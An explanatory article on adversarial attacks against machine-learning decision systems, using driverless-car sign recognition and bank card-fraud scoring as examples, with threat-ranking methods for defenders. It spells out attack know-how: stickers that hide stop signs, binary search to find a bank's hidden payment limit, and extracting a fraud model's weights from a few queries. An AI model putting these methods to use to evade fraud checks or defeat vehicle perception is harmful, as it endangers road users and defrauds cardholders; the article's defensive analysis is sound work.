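# Protecting machine-learning decision systems against manipulated inputs and sensors

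## How false input reaches a decision system

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. A trained model responds to patterns in its input, including some that have little to do with what its builders wanted it to detect. Someone who finds such a pattern and can present it to the model can steer the output. This is most dangerous in a decision system, which is a chain of sensors or data feeds, one or more learned models, and rules that turn the models' outputs into actions such as braking a car or refusing a payment. A trigger is an input pattern that reliably produces a particular response from such a system.

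The first targets were spam filters. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and separately Lowd and Meek, showed that linear filters were vulnerable to what researchers now call adversarial examples, which are inputs altered by calculation so that a model misclassifies them, often in ways a person would not notice or mind. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently showed that neural networks, including image classifiers, had the same weakness, although many researchers had hoped that more complex models would hold up better. By 2017 researchers had extended the attacks to physical objects, using printed eyeglass frames to mislead face recognition and black and white stickers to make a classifier misread road signs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology,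 traces the idea back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988.

### A car at a stop sign, a card at a checkout

A Waymo driverless taxi approaching a stop sign uses input from several sensors and a stored map. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, the LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) supplies three-dimensional geometry, and the radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Waymo maps the stop signs in an area before service begins there, and the car finds its position by matching the map against live sensor data instead of relying on GPS alone.

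Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the later stages. One model fuses the camera, LiDAR and radar data into a description of the objects around the car. A slower vision-language model interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle in the road. A decoder then predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car, and a separate onboard layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic law. At a stop sign, for example, light reaches a camera chip, the system labels the sign and estimates its distance, the decoder generates a path that ends at the stop line, and the car brakes.

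The final check on a planned path can enforce a stop sign only if the sign appears in the data it receives. If the evidence for the sign was lost at an earlier stage and the map does not show the sign, the checking software will find no violation in a path straight through the junction. The map cannot make up for lost evidence of a temporary stop sign put up that morning, because it will not include the sign yet.

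False signs can also appear without an attacker. A stop sign may be reflected in a shop window or shown in an advertisement on the back of a bus, and LiDAR data helps to distinguish these from real signs (Waymo, 2021). A model's misreading also does not always make the car act wrongly. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a 2024 measurement study of commercial systems, found that many of them keep a detected sign in memory until the vehicle has passed its position. A hiding attack, which makes the system miss a real sign, therefore has to work for much of the approach, because one correct detection restores the sign. The same memory helps an appearing attack, which makes the system report a sign that is not there.

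The second example is a bank's automatic check on card payments. When a customer pays, the merchant's bank sends a request through a card network to the customer's bank, which approves or declines it, as Visa (2026) describes the process. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* divides the checking into five layers:

1. The terminal checks the PIN, the card's status, the balance and the spending limit.
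2. Blocking rules refuse certain requests outright, using only the information in the request itself.
3. Scoring rules, which investigators write by hand, add context. One example gives a fraud score of 0.95 if the previous payment took place on another continent less than an hour earlier.
4. A learned model estimates the probability of fraud from many features at once.
5. Human investigators look at the most suspicious cases, call the cardholder and label the payment genuine or fraudulent.

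Layers three and four use aggregated features, which summarise the card's past: average spending, the number of payments that day, and the location of earlier purchases. The investigators can check only a few alerts a day, and their labels go back into the system as training data.

The fraud model can run at different points in a payment. In the handbook's version it runs just after authorisation, so its main effect is to block the card against further fraud, and if it misses a fraud the thief keeps a working card. Visa's network scores the payment before the cardholder's bank decides on it, so a missed fraud means the payment goes through. According to Visa's *Risk Essentials*, the network evaluates more than 500 attributes in about a millisecond, drawing on up to two years of account history. Visa says the bank then uses the score to approve the payment, decline it or flag it for follow-up.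 The law may also set part of the decision rule. According to the European Banking Authority, EU payment providers may use a particular exemption for low-risk payments only if a real-time analysis has found none of six specified warning signs, such as abnormal spending.

An outsider can see and change only some of the data that a payment-fraud detector uses. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) divides a payment's features into those the fraudster controls, such as the amount; those the fraudster knows but cannot change, such as the card number; and those the fraudster cannot see, such as the payment history used to compute aggregates. Malware on the victim's device could reveal that history, but this takes far more work than stealing a card.

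### Why a small chosen change works when noise does not

Both examples contain a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. The input is a list of d numbers, called features, such as the brightness values of an image or the amount and time of a payment. Each possible input is a point in d-dimensional space. The classifier computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of points where their scores are equal, so a tiny change to an input near the boundary can change its label.

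The simplest case is a linear score,

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b,

where the weights w and the constant b come from training, and the output is "stop sign" whenever s is positive. Suppose an attacker may change each feature by at most e and wants the score to fall. The worst choice for the defender is to lower every feature that has a positive weight and raise every feature that has a negative one. Each change then pushes the same way, and the score drops by

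e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

If the average size of a weight is m, the drop is e·m·d, which grows in proportion to the number of features, d. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that this is the main reason adversarial examples exist.

Random noise of the same size per feature has much less effect because its pushes mostly cancel. Its average effect on the score is zero, and with weights of similar size its typical effect is about e·m·√d. In an invented but plausible example, an image has 150,000 brightness values between 0 and 1, each weight has size 0.01, and the score is 6 in favour of "stop sign". The weights' sizes add up to 1,500, so changing each value by 0.004 in the direction that lowers the score brings it to zero. That change is about one step on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary image file. Random noise would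 need an amplitude of about 1.5 per value to typically shift the score by 6, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the deliberately chosen change on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The change altered each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, which is visible but leaves the digits easy to read, and it raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also tested training on randomly perturbed images as a defense, but a neural network that had misread 89.4% of adversarial digits still misread between 86% and 90% of them. Training on adversarial examples, known as adversarial training, cut the figure to 17.9%.

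Modern networks are not linear, but their decision boundaries can be flat enough near a given input for the same arithmetic to hold. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the boundary curves only slightly, random noise must be about √d times larger than the smallest chosen change to alter the label of an input with d values. For the photographs they used, √d is about 400. If an attacker can change the input only along m randomly selected directions, the factor becomes √(d/m), so an attacker limited to one hundredth of the directions needs a change only about ten times the minimum. On four image networks, the measured values came within about 10% of this formula. Good results on tests with rain, blur or sensor noise are therefore weak evidence that a system will withstand chosen inputs, even if the attacker has only partial control over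 them.

*A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, a 2018 paper built around a two-dimensional toy problem, argues that adversarial examples exist when the decision boundary lies close to the data, whatever the number of features. The linear formula allows for this because the change needed to flip the label is the score divided by the sum of the weights' sizes, and extra features can raise both the score and the sum. The card check has hundreds of features, where an image has many thousands, and the fraudster sets only a few. The sum therefore covers only those few weights, so flipping the label takes a larger change for the same score. Larger changes can still work because, as Lunghi and colleagues point out, people look at very few payments, and an odd-looking one succeeds just as well if the automatic checks accept it.

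Researchers still don't know why training so often leaves the decision boundary close to ordinary inputs. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed that models rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on clean data but that a small change destroys. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute much of the problem to superposition, in which a network packs more features into its internal representation than it has dimensions, so the features interfere. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to combine the two explanations in a toy network with 100 features and 20 internal dimensions. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 features that Elimadi had designed as non-robust. This result may not carry over to real classifiers, because those features had a thirtieth of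 the amplitude of the others and the toy network only reconstructed its input.

A defender, at any rate, has no agreed cause to remove.

### Four routes in

An outsider can bring false input into either system by four routes, which differ in what the attacker has to touch.

| Route | Car at the stop sign | Card payment |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the thing observed | Stickers on the sign, or a fake sign by the road | A fraudulent purchase of an ordinary-looking amount |
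| Spoofing the sensor | False laser echoes or false satellite positioning signals | A false location or device identity from the payer's phone |
| Falsifying the record | A map with the sign missing | Doctored account history or merchant details |
| Tampering with training | Wrongly labelled sign images in the training data | Frauds that enter the training data with the label "genuine" |

An attacker can alter the object a sensor observes while the sensor keeps working correctly. A camera accurately records an altered sign, so testing the camera will not reveal a fault. In spoofing, the attacker sends a false signal to a sensor or data feed, which processes it as real. The measurement itself is then wrong, and a second, independent measurement may contradict it. A falsified record can do harm long after the attacker has gone, because the system looks the data up instead of measuring it again.

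Outsiders can influence training because both systems learn from their own operation. Waymo's software flags poor driving on the road, generates better alternatives as training data and tests the result in simulation before release. The bank's model learns from the investigators' labels, and a fraud that nobody reports may never be labeled correctly.

An intruder who breaks into the car's computer or the bank's servers doesn't need any of these routes. Vassilev and colleagues leave such break-ins to conventional cybersecurity, but anyone defending a real system has to guard against both break-ins and false input.

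### Goal, access and knowledge

The NIST taxonomy separates attacks during training from attacks on a deployed model, then classifies them by three attributes of the attacker, starting with the goal. An attack on availability denies other people timely use of the system, an attack on integrity makes it produce the output the attacker wants, and an attack on privacy extracts information about the model or its training data. Hiding the stop sign is an attack on integrity. So is an evasion attack on the card check, where the fraudster changes the input to a trained model so that it gives the wrong output. An attacker may extract the model only to prepare for one of these integrity attacks.

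The second question is what the attacker has access to. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities: control of the training data, the training labels, the model, its source code, and the inputs to the deployed model, plus the ability to send queries and observe the responses. They list label control mainly to mark a restriction, since some attackers can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels. An attacker who can only put stickers on physical objects has just one of the six capabilities, control of the deployed model's inputs.

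Finally, attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows its inner workings, while a black-box attacker can only observe what it does. Gray-box attackers fall in between. The fraudster whom Lunghi and colleagues describe is gray-box, with a general idea of how the bank builds its features but no access to the model's weights. Testers still use white-box attacks because a system that withstands the best-informed attacker does not depend on secrecy.

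Real attackers often manipulate inputs without any calculation. Vassilev and colleagues cite a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, and the attackers had relied on simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images. A test plan that contains only optimised attacks would miss such methods.

Triggers also fall into two kinds, depending on the access the attacker needs. A found trigger is a by-product of ordinary training on untampered data, and the attacker needs only to discover it and present it to the system. A planted trigger is one that someone inserted during training. It produces a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. In the NIST scheme, backdoor attacks are the only ones that require control of both the training data and the deployed input,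 although an attacker who controls the source code can also insert a backdoor. Strict control over training data and suppliers makes triggers harder to plant, but it does not prevent found triggers, which a model can acquire from a clean dataset.

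## Tracing a false input to a harmful decision

A trigger that fools a model does harm only if the error persists through every step between the model's output and the system's action. In a car, those steps include sensor fusion (the merging of several sensors into one estimate), the software that tracks objects from frame to frame, and the planner. Many published attacks measure success only at the model's output, which leaves defenders with a long list of high success rates and little idea which attacks deserve work. Defenders can shorten the list with little effort by tracing each attack through to the action.

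### The error-propagation graph

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey), reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences for cars, ground robots and drones, and drew the attacks as graphs. Each graph has three kinds of node:

- an attack node, where someone alters an object or sends a false signal
- an error node, which is a wrong value inside the system, such as a detected car that does not exist
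- an impact node, which is a physical result such as a collision or hard braking

Each arrow between nodes has a condition that must hold before the error can pass along it. An arrow may start from several nodes at once. For example, the arrow for sensor fusion leads from separate camera and LiDAR errors to a fused error, on the condition that the false evidence outweighs the true. Researchers have done little to test this condition. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning in the survey, they had evaluated only 4 under sensor fusion.

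The other conditions depend mostly on three properties of the error. Precision is how exactly the attacker controls it. Continuity is whether it lasts for one frame, several frames or every frame. Distance is how close to the vehicle the false object appears. Simple rules give each property a coarse grade. For example, an attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames gets at most "medium" for continuity. A tracker can raise that to "high" because it bridges gaps between detections. Trajectory prediction, which forecasts where other road users will go, passes on only errors with high continuity. Only an error close to the vehicle leads to hard braking or a collision.

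In the survey's worked example, an attacker uses false laser returns to make a car's LiDAR report a phantom vehicle ahead. The simplest version places the phantom directly in front of the car, so the planner brakes. But nearby objects return dense, detailed data, and Zhang and colleagues judge that faking one within 5 metres of a modern sensor remains difficult. A longer path avoids this problem by using a moving phantom at middle distance, where spoofing is easier. The tracker joins the detections into a track, the predictor extends the track into the car's path, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted conflict. This requires the attacker to keep the phantom moving consistently over many frames. The survey derives this path from published spoofing capabilities and does not test it on a car. Still, a defender who tested only close phantoms would rule out the attack too early.

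The graph has to come from the software the system runs. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, uses its neural predictor only for close objects on roads without clear lane markings, and it makes no prediction for objects that barely move. One published attack places objects around a parked car so that a victim vehicle predicts the parked car will pull out. That path does not exist in Apollo, because Apollo makes no prediction for a parked car.

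Other paths can lead to harm even without an attacker. In a simulation on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues switched a nearby vehicle's label between "car" and "motorcycle". After half a second the tracker discarded the car's history, leaving the predictor too little data to forecast its movement. A similar failure occurred in March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, summarises the official investigation. The system changed its classification of the woman at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, and every change erased her track. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. Crash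 and near-miss reports are therefore a good place to look for paths that an attacker could reuse.

Of 15 vehicle-security experts who reviewed the survey's graphs, 73% thought an expert could draw one for a familiar paper in under an hour. Only 53% approved of how the graphs handle uncertainty, so testing is still necessary, though a graph can show where to do it.

The same method applies to the card check, with different units. A fraudster can control the amount of a payment precisely but has almost no control over the card's history. Continuity becomes the number of payments that must be approved before the fraud pays off, and each payment changes the averages and counts used in the next score. Time replaces distance, measured by how soon the goods or money can no longer be recovered. If the bank blocks the card after one bad payment, a wrong score costs only that payment, so the loss becomes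 large only if the same trick works on many cards.

### Four commercial cars on a rooftop

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* provides some of the best evidence on how much of an attack's effect carries over to a finished product. The researchers used stickers to try to hide signs from four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States. They reproduced three published methods and generated stickers with each on two surrogate models, stand-ins that an attacker can study. One car read only stop signs, two read only speed-limit signs, and one read both, which made five functions to attack and 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations.

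The team drove past the signs three times for each combination, at 5 mph in afternoon sun on the roof of a parking structure. An attack counted as a success only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the stickers had no effect in any run. In the other two, they worked in all three runs, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The papers that introduced the methods had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred from one model to another. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, whose speed-limit function was not affected by any of the stickers.

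Published success rates did not predict which stickers would work. The method with the highest published success rate, 89.8%, fooled none of the four cars, although its inventors had reported success against a commercial vehicle. One of the two stickers that worked came from a method with a published rate of 18.9%.

The researchers ran each combination only three times, so some of the 28 failures may be attacks that work occasionally. A sticker that worked 30% of the time would fail all three runs about a third of the time. The researchers doubted that a few more runs would change the results, since each drive already gave the car many chances to detect the sign. The results also apply only to driver-assistance systems that seem to read signs by camera alone, not to robotaxis with LiDAR and a stored map.

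The 6.67% average is misleading for someone defending one of these cars because it includes stickers that a real attacker would discard. An attacker can rent the same model, try stickers until one works, and then use that sticker against every car of that model. By this measure, one car in four had a safety function that an attacker could reliably switch off after trying six stickers, at least in sunshine and at low speed.

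### How a remembered sign changes the odds

The researchers suspected that the cars' memory for signs, mentioned in the previous section, explained many of the failures. To test for this memory, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still retained the sign after a minute, whereas ordinary object tracking usually drops an object within three seconds.

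With such a memory, success per frame no longer gives the chance of success per drive. Suppose that the car can detect a sign over a distance d, that it travels at speed v, and that it needs to see the sign for a time t to store it. It then has about

n = d / (v × t)

separate chances to store the sign. If a hiding attack has success rates h₁, h₂ and so on at these chances, and the chances are independent, the probability that it hides the sign for the whole approach is

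h₁ × h₂ × … × h_n.

An appearing attack with success rates a₁, a₂ and so on needs only one success, so its overall probability is

1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − a_n).

When n = 20, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance succeeds overall with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time at each chance succeeds overall with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

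A car that needs one second to store a sign gets roughly twenty chances to do so over 45 metres at 5 mph. At 30 mph it gets only three or four, and the same hiding attack succeeds about 70% of the time. The slow rooftop test therefore made hiding attacks harder than they would be at normal road speeds, so its low success rate may understate the danger.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* applies its versions of these formulas to printed attacks measured outdoors, for speeds of 25 to 35 mph. One sticker hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its calculated success rate over a whole approach was 6.6%, partly because it worked in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres from the sign. The formulas can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. One research team's attack for hiding a sign had a per-frame success rate about three times higher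 than its attack for faking one, but with memory included, the fake sign succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hidden one 45.1%. For the same reason, a defence against hiding needs to restore only one detection, while a defence against a fake sign has to hold every time the attack has a chance to succeed.

These figures assume that the chances are independent, but on a real approach they are not, because the sticker, the light and the camera stay the same from one second to the next. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the appearing attack 10%, as at a single chance. Real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose that the hiding attack works 99% of the time at each chance on the 85% of approaches where conditions suit it, and 39% of the time on the rest. The average is still 90%, but over 20 chances the attack succeeds about 70% of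 the time, compared with 12% if the chances were independent. For the mirror-image appearing attack, the figure drops from 88% to about 30%.

The rooftop results hint at strong correlation, since every combination either failed all three times or worked all three times. Memory also cannot explain all the failed attacks, because none of the six stickers tested on the one car without memory fooled it, and the car that two stickers did fool has memory. Testers should therefore measure success over whole approaches and use the formulas only as a rough guide.

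The same arithmetic applies to payments. A thief who has twenty stolen cards and needs only one payment to go through is like the appearing attacker, but one who needs twenty payments in a row to go through on a single card is like the hiding attacker. The outcomes are again correlated, because one model scores all the payments and a pattern that passes once tends to pass again.

### Overstated or undermeasured

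Researchers interpret this gap between laboratory and field in two ways. Some conclude that the practical danger is overstated. The RAND report, written for the US Department of Defense with references that run to 2022, judged most attacks that hide objects to be possible in theory but infeasible in practice. The researchers drove a Jeep fitted with adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that make a vision model misread a scene, and filmed it from a drone. They assumed the attacker had complete knowledge of the detection models. When they added the patches to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero on all three models. The printed patches interfered with detection only while the drone was below about 100 feet, because the camera could not resolve the pattern from higher up. The researchers estimated that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft would take a patch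 at least the size of a football field.

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues add that even if a patch worked in 99% of frames, a 30-frame-per-second system would still detect the vehicle every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. That figure also depends on errors being uncorrelated, which is doubtful for frames a thirtieth of a second apart.

In one comparison, crude attacks disrupted a speaker-identification system more than a calculated one did. The system initially recognised 82% of voice clips. An attack optimised for use against transcription software cut this to 70%, adding static cut it to 56%, and slightly lowering the sampling rate cut it to 32%.

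Other sceptics point to what attackers are known to do. Apruzzese and colleagues summed up their view as "real attackers don't compute gradients". A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the model's error, and most white-box attacks depend on it. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese's team could not identify a real attacker who used one. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for systems that detect network intrusions, and describes simple blind changes to the traffic as more practical. But it relies on the earlier work, so it adds no new evidence about what attackers do now. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases,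 most of them from the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS. In some, academics had attacked real products without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to.

These arguments are narrower than they look. The RAND team studied only attacks that hide objects. It left decoys, which make false objects appear, for later work, although a system with a memory makes such attacks easier. The team's patches failed because of distance, but a sticker on a stop sign does not have to work from a high-flying aircraft. Secrecy gave little protection in a separate test on small digital images. An attacker with full knowledge cut a classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8%, and one who knew neither the model's design nor its training data still cut it to 18%. Attackers can also do without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that someone could find evasive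 files by trial and error. A successful evasion may also leave no alert, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence that none occurred.

The other reading is that nobody has measured the danger properly. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) surveyed 48 studies of attacks on the perception systems of autonomous vehicles and found that only 15 included real-world tests. Fewer still covered varied weather and light. Most used white-box or digital set-ups, which are easier to run. Only 7 dealt with systems that fuse several sensors, and none looked at attacks that degrade a sensor gradually over months.

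Khan and colleagues attribute the gap to practical causes. Whole-vehicle tests need closed tracks, safety drivers and instrumented cars, and manufacturers rarely give academics access to their fusion software. Common driving simulators do not model details such as the timing of laser pulses or how a bright beam saturates a camera. Researchers also tend to assume that fusion is secure because it is redundant, and many recommend it as a defence without testing it against the attack they demonstrated.

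A published attack will probably fail if it is used unchanged against a particular product. However, only testing that product can show whether any attack works on it, and few such tests are public. Defenders should therefore discount the headline success rates, but they should not assume that an untested path is safe.

### Ranking the attacks

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues recommend starting a threat assessment with whether an adversary wants to interfere, what they could plausibly do, what resources they would need, and what the defender could do about it. If someone has a motive to carry out an attack, the rest of the assessment consists of four checks.

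1. Reach. Draw the path from the altered input to the harmful action and write the condition on each arrow. If a condition cannot hold, set the attack aside and record which one. If nobody knows whether it can hold, test it.
2. Cost. Count the equipment, knowledge, access and risk of getting caught, then compare the total with the cheapest other way to cause the same harm. Someone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it. A sticker deserves more attention if it hides the sign from cars while people nearby notice nothing.
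3. Repeatability. Work out whether the attack has to succeed at every chance or only once, and whether it works on every copy of the product. Include the time needed for a fix. When the RAND team placed simulated radar reflectors on vehicles, their detector's score fell from 57% to 32%, and retraining brought it back to 56%.
4. Harm. Take the worst action that the path can lead to and multiply by the number of times it could happen before anyone steps in. A trick that gets a €40 payment approved is a nuisance on one card and a €400,000 loss on ten thousand.

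Among the attacks that pass the first check, those that take few resources and can be repeated rank highest, in order of harm. An attack that takes many resources and works only once stays on the list if it could kill someone. The attacks set aside at the first check need rechecking whenever a sensor, a model or a planning rule changes, because the change can open a path that was closed when the graph was drawn.

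## Measuring what an outsider can learn by watching and testing

Finding a trigger is part of the work of an attack. An attacker who does not know how a system responds has to watch it at work or send it queries, which are inputs sent to observe the system's response. Defenders can estimate how many queries it takes to learn a given secret and compare that with the number an outsider could realistically send. If the outsider can send enough, the secret offers little protection.

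### Traffic cones

In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Each taxi stayed still until someone removed the cone. The activists needed no access to the software, and anyone who saw a video of the trick could repeat it.

Since Waymo opened its service in Denver, a man there has been stopping his Toyota in front of its taxis, setting cones around them and throwing eggs at them. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* puts the total at about 30 incidents since September 2026. Waymo reported seven of them to the police, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), which reposts a news report. Prosecutors have declined to file charges, though they are still collecting evidence. Cleaning has cost Waymo about $2,000, or less than $70 per incident, and the cars also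 spent time out of service.

*Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) offers two explanations of why cones stop the cars: their programming treats cones as marking a no-go zone, and a cone can block a camera. The man in Denver does not need to know which is right to trap a car. His case is weaker evidence about cones than the San Francisco one, because a Toyota parked across the front of the car would hold up a human driver too, and the cones only close off the way around it.

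An observer can learn a trigger quickly if the response is consistent. Someone who sees ten taxis in a row stop for a cone can be 95% confident that the trick works at least 74% of the time, because a less reliable trick would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The result probably applies to every car that runs the same software. The company has no log of who was watching, and it can't easily make the response less predictable, since a taxi that sometimes drove through cones would be dangerous. An attacker who only wants the taxis to stop can therefore exploit the safe response.

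A defender can measure how much a product reveals to outsiders by asking someone without inside knowledge to watch it for a few days and write down every input that seems to produce a fixed response.

### A hidden limit in ten tests

Many systems give outsiders only a yes or a no. Suppose that a bank refuses payments above a secret limit somewhere between 0 and 10,000 euros. An attacker tries 5,000. A refusal means that the limit is lower, so the next test is 2,500, and each answer halves the remaining range. If the limit is 3,700, four tests narrow it to between 3,125 and 3,750. Ten tests narrow it to a range of 10,000 / 2¹⁰, or just under 10 euros. In general, finding a limit within a range R to a precision p takes about

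log₂(R / p)

tests. Ten more tests make the result about a thousand times finer.

The bank can lengthen the search by blocking a card after a set number of refusals. If it blocks the card at the first refusal, the attacker has to start low and raise the amount in steps of 10 euros, which can take 999 payments. If it blocks at the second refusal, the attacker needs at most 45 payments, and at the third, at most 19. These figures come from a counting rule. With t tests and up to k refusals, an attacker can tell apart at most C(t,0) + C(t,1) + … + C(t,k) ranges, where C(t,i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of t. Here there are 1,000 ranges. However, an attacker with ten cards can use one refusal on each and again needs only ten tests.

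If the bank draws a new random limit between 3,200 and 4,200 for every payment, the attacker's search no longer settles on one number, but an attacker who only wants payments to go through can stay just under 3,200. Giving each card its own fixed limit is better, because tests on one card then reveal little about the limit on another.

Real filters weigh many features at once, but an attacker can get past a filter without reconstructing it. Building on this idea, Lowd and Meek asked in 2005 how many yes-or-no queries an attacker needs to find an input that passes the filter and differs as little as possible from the one the attacker wanted to send. For linear filters with continuous features, the number of queries grows polynomially with the number of features, so the search takes longer with extra features but remains feasible.

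### Walking along the boundary

In a decision-based attack on an image classifier, the attacker sees only the final label and can use the same halving search. The attacker starts with the original picture and any other picture that gets a different label, such as random noise. The label changes somewhere on the straight line between the two, and halving finds that point. The picture there lies on the decision boundary but usually looks little like the original.

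The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues published in 2018, then takes small random steps along the boundary. It keeps a step only if the label is still wrong and the picture has moved closer to the original. After thousands of steps the picture looks like the original, and the model still misreads it. In symbols, if x is the original and v is a direction of change, the attacker wants the direction that minimises

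g(v) = the smallest r for which the model mislabels x + r·v.

Later attacks choose their steps better. Some send a batch of slightly different pictures and use the labels to estimate which way the boundary faces. Others change every pixel value by the same amount, so the attacker only has to find which values to raise and which to lower. They flip these choices one block at a time, in smaller and smaller blocks, and keep each flip that brings the boundary closer.

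Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improved both stages in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*. Their attack starts with a pattern computed from the original image's texture, which requires no queries. Changing the image in the direction of this pattern changes the label, on average, at 8% of the brightness range from the original, compared with 35% for the starting direction of ADBA, the strongest earlier attack. It then flips patches that belong together instead of dividing the image into equal blocks, which reduces about 150,000 separate values to between 6,000 and 20,000 patches.

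The test used 200 photographs and a standard image classifier, ResNet-50. Each attack could change each pixel value by at most 5% of the brightness range. The table gives the share of photographs that each attack caused the classifier to mislabel.

| Queries allowed | HopSkipJump (2020) | ADBA | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 22.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 15% | 49.5% | 66% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 87.5% | 92% |
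| 1,000 | 20.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 3,000 | 23% | 99% | 100% |

Half of the successful attacks needed 39 or fewer of the 3,000 queries allowed. The attack also worked on commercial image-labelling services from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu, succeeding on 75% to 100% of images after about 20 queries on average. Against an object detector, the type of model that finds signs in a camera image, it succeeded on about 40% of images within 50 queries.

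The number of queries a black-box attack needs has fallen quickly. The original Boundary Attack took 30,000 to 35,000 queries in tests by Lee, Fang and Chang (2026, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*). In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that recent attacks need "typically less than 1000", although the set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison. A defender who set a query limit a few years ago should reassess it.

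The new figures all measure model errors on exact digital images, not printed patterns. Any wrong label counted as a success, even if it named a similar class. Adversarial training lowers the success rate. Against a network trained this way, the attack succeeded on only about half of the images with 1,000 queries.

### What a score gives away

Some systems return a score, such as a probability of fraud, which can reveal far more per query than a label. Consider a logistic model, which computes a linear score from its features and turns it into a probability. This one has two features, weights of 2 and −1, and an offset of 0.5:

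z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The attacker knows none of these numbers but can undo the last step, because the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal z. Three queries are enough:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 |

The first row gives the offset, 0.5. Subtracting it from the other two gives the weights, 2 and −1, so the attacker has a complete copy of the model.

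Model extraction means reconstructing a model from its responses to queries. Tramèr and colleagues described the general case in 2016. A logistic model with d features has d + 1 unknown parameters, and each exact score gives one linear equation in those parameters, so d + 1 well-chosen queries recover them all.

An attacker can still estimate the weights when the model rounds its scores. With one decimal place, the three answers are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and the attacker calculates weights of about 1.8 and −0.8, which are accurate enough to show which feature to change and in which direction. If the model returns only labels, the attacker can find a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the gap between two inputs with different labels. Each point takes about ten queries, and d points fix the boundary of a linear model with d features. For 500 features, hiding the scores raises the number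 of queries needed from 501 to about 5,000.

In these formulas, d is the number of features that the attacker can vary. The other features stay constant during the tests and only shift the offset. A fraudster who can set perhaps five of a fraud model's 500 features may therefore learn the part of the model that matters to them from six exact scores.

Neural networks have too many unknowns for this arithmetic, so attackers usually use the score to guide changes to the input instead of solving for the model. Square Attack, for example, recolours a randomly placed square in the image and keeps the change if the correct label's score falls relative to the other labels' scores. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) tested this attack on three networks with 2,500 queries per image, using only images that the networks had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to between 1.6% and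 15.1%.

### Practising on a stand-in

An attacker who can send only a few queries to a system can develop the attack mostly on a surrogate model. The attacker trains or downloads a similar model, builds a white-box attack on it, and tries the result on the real system. If the attack transfers, the real system may receive only one suspicious input.

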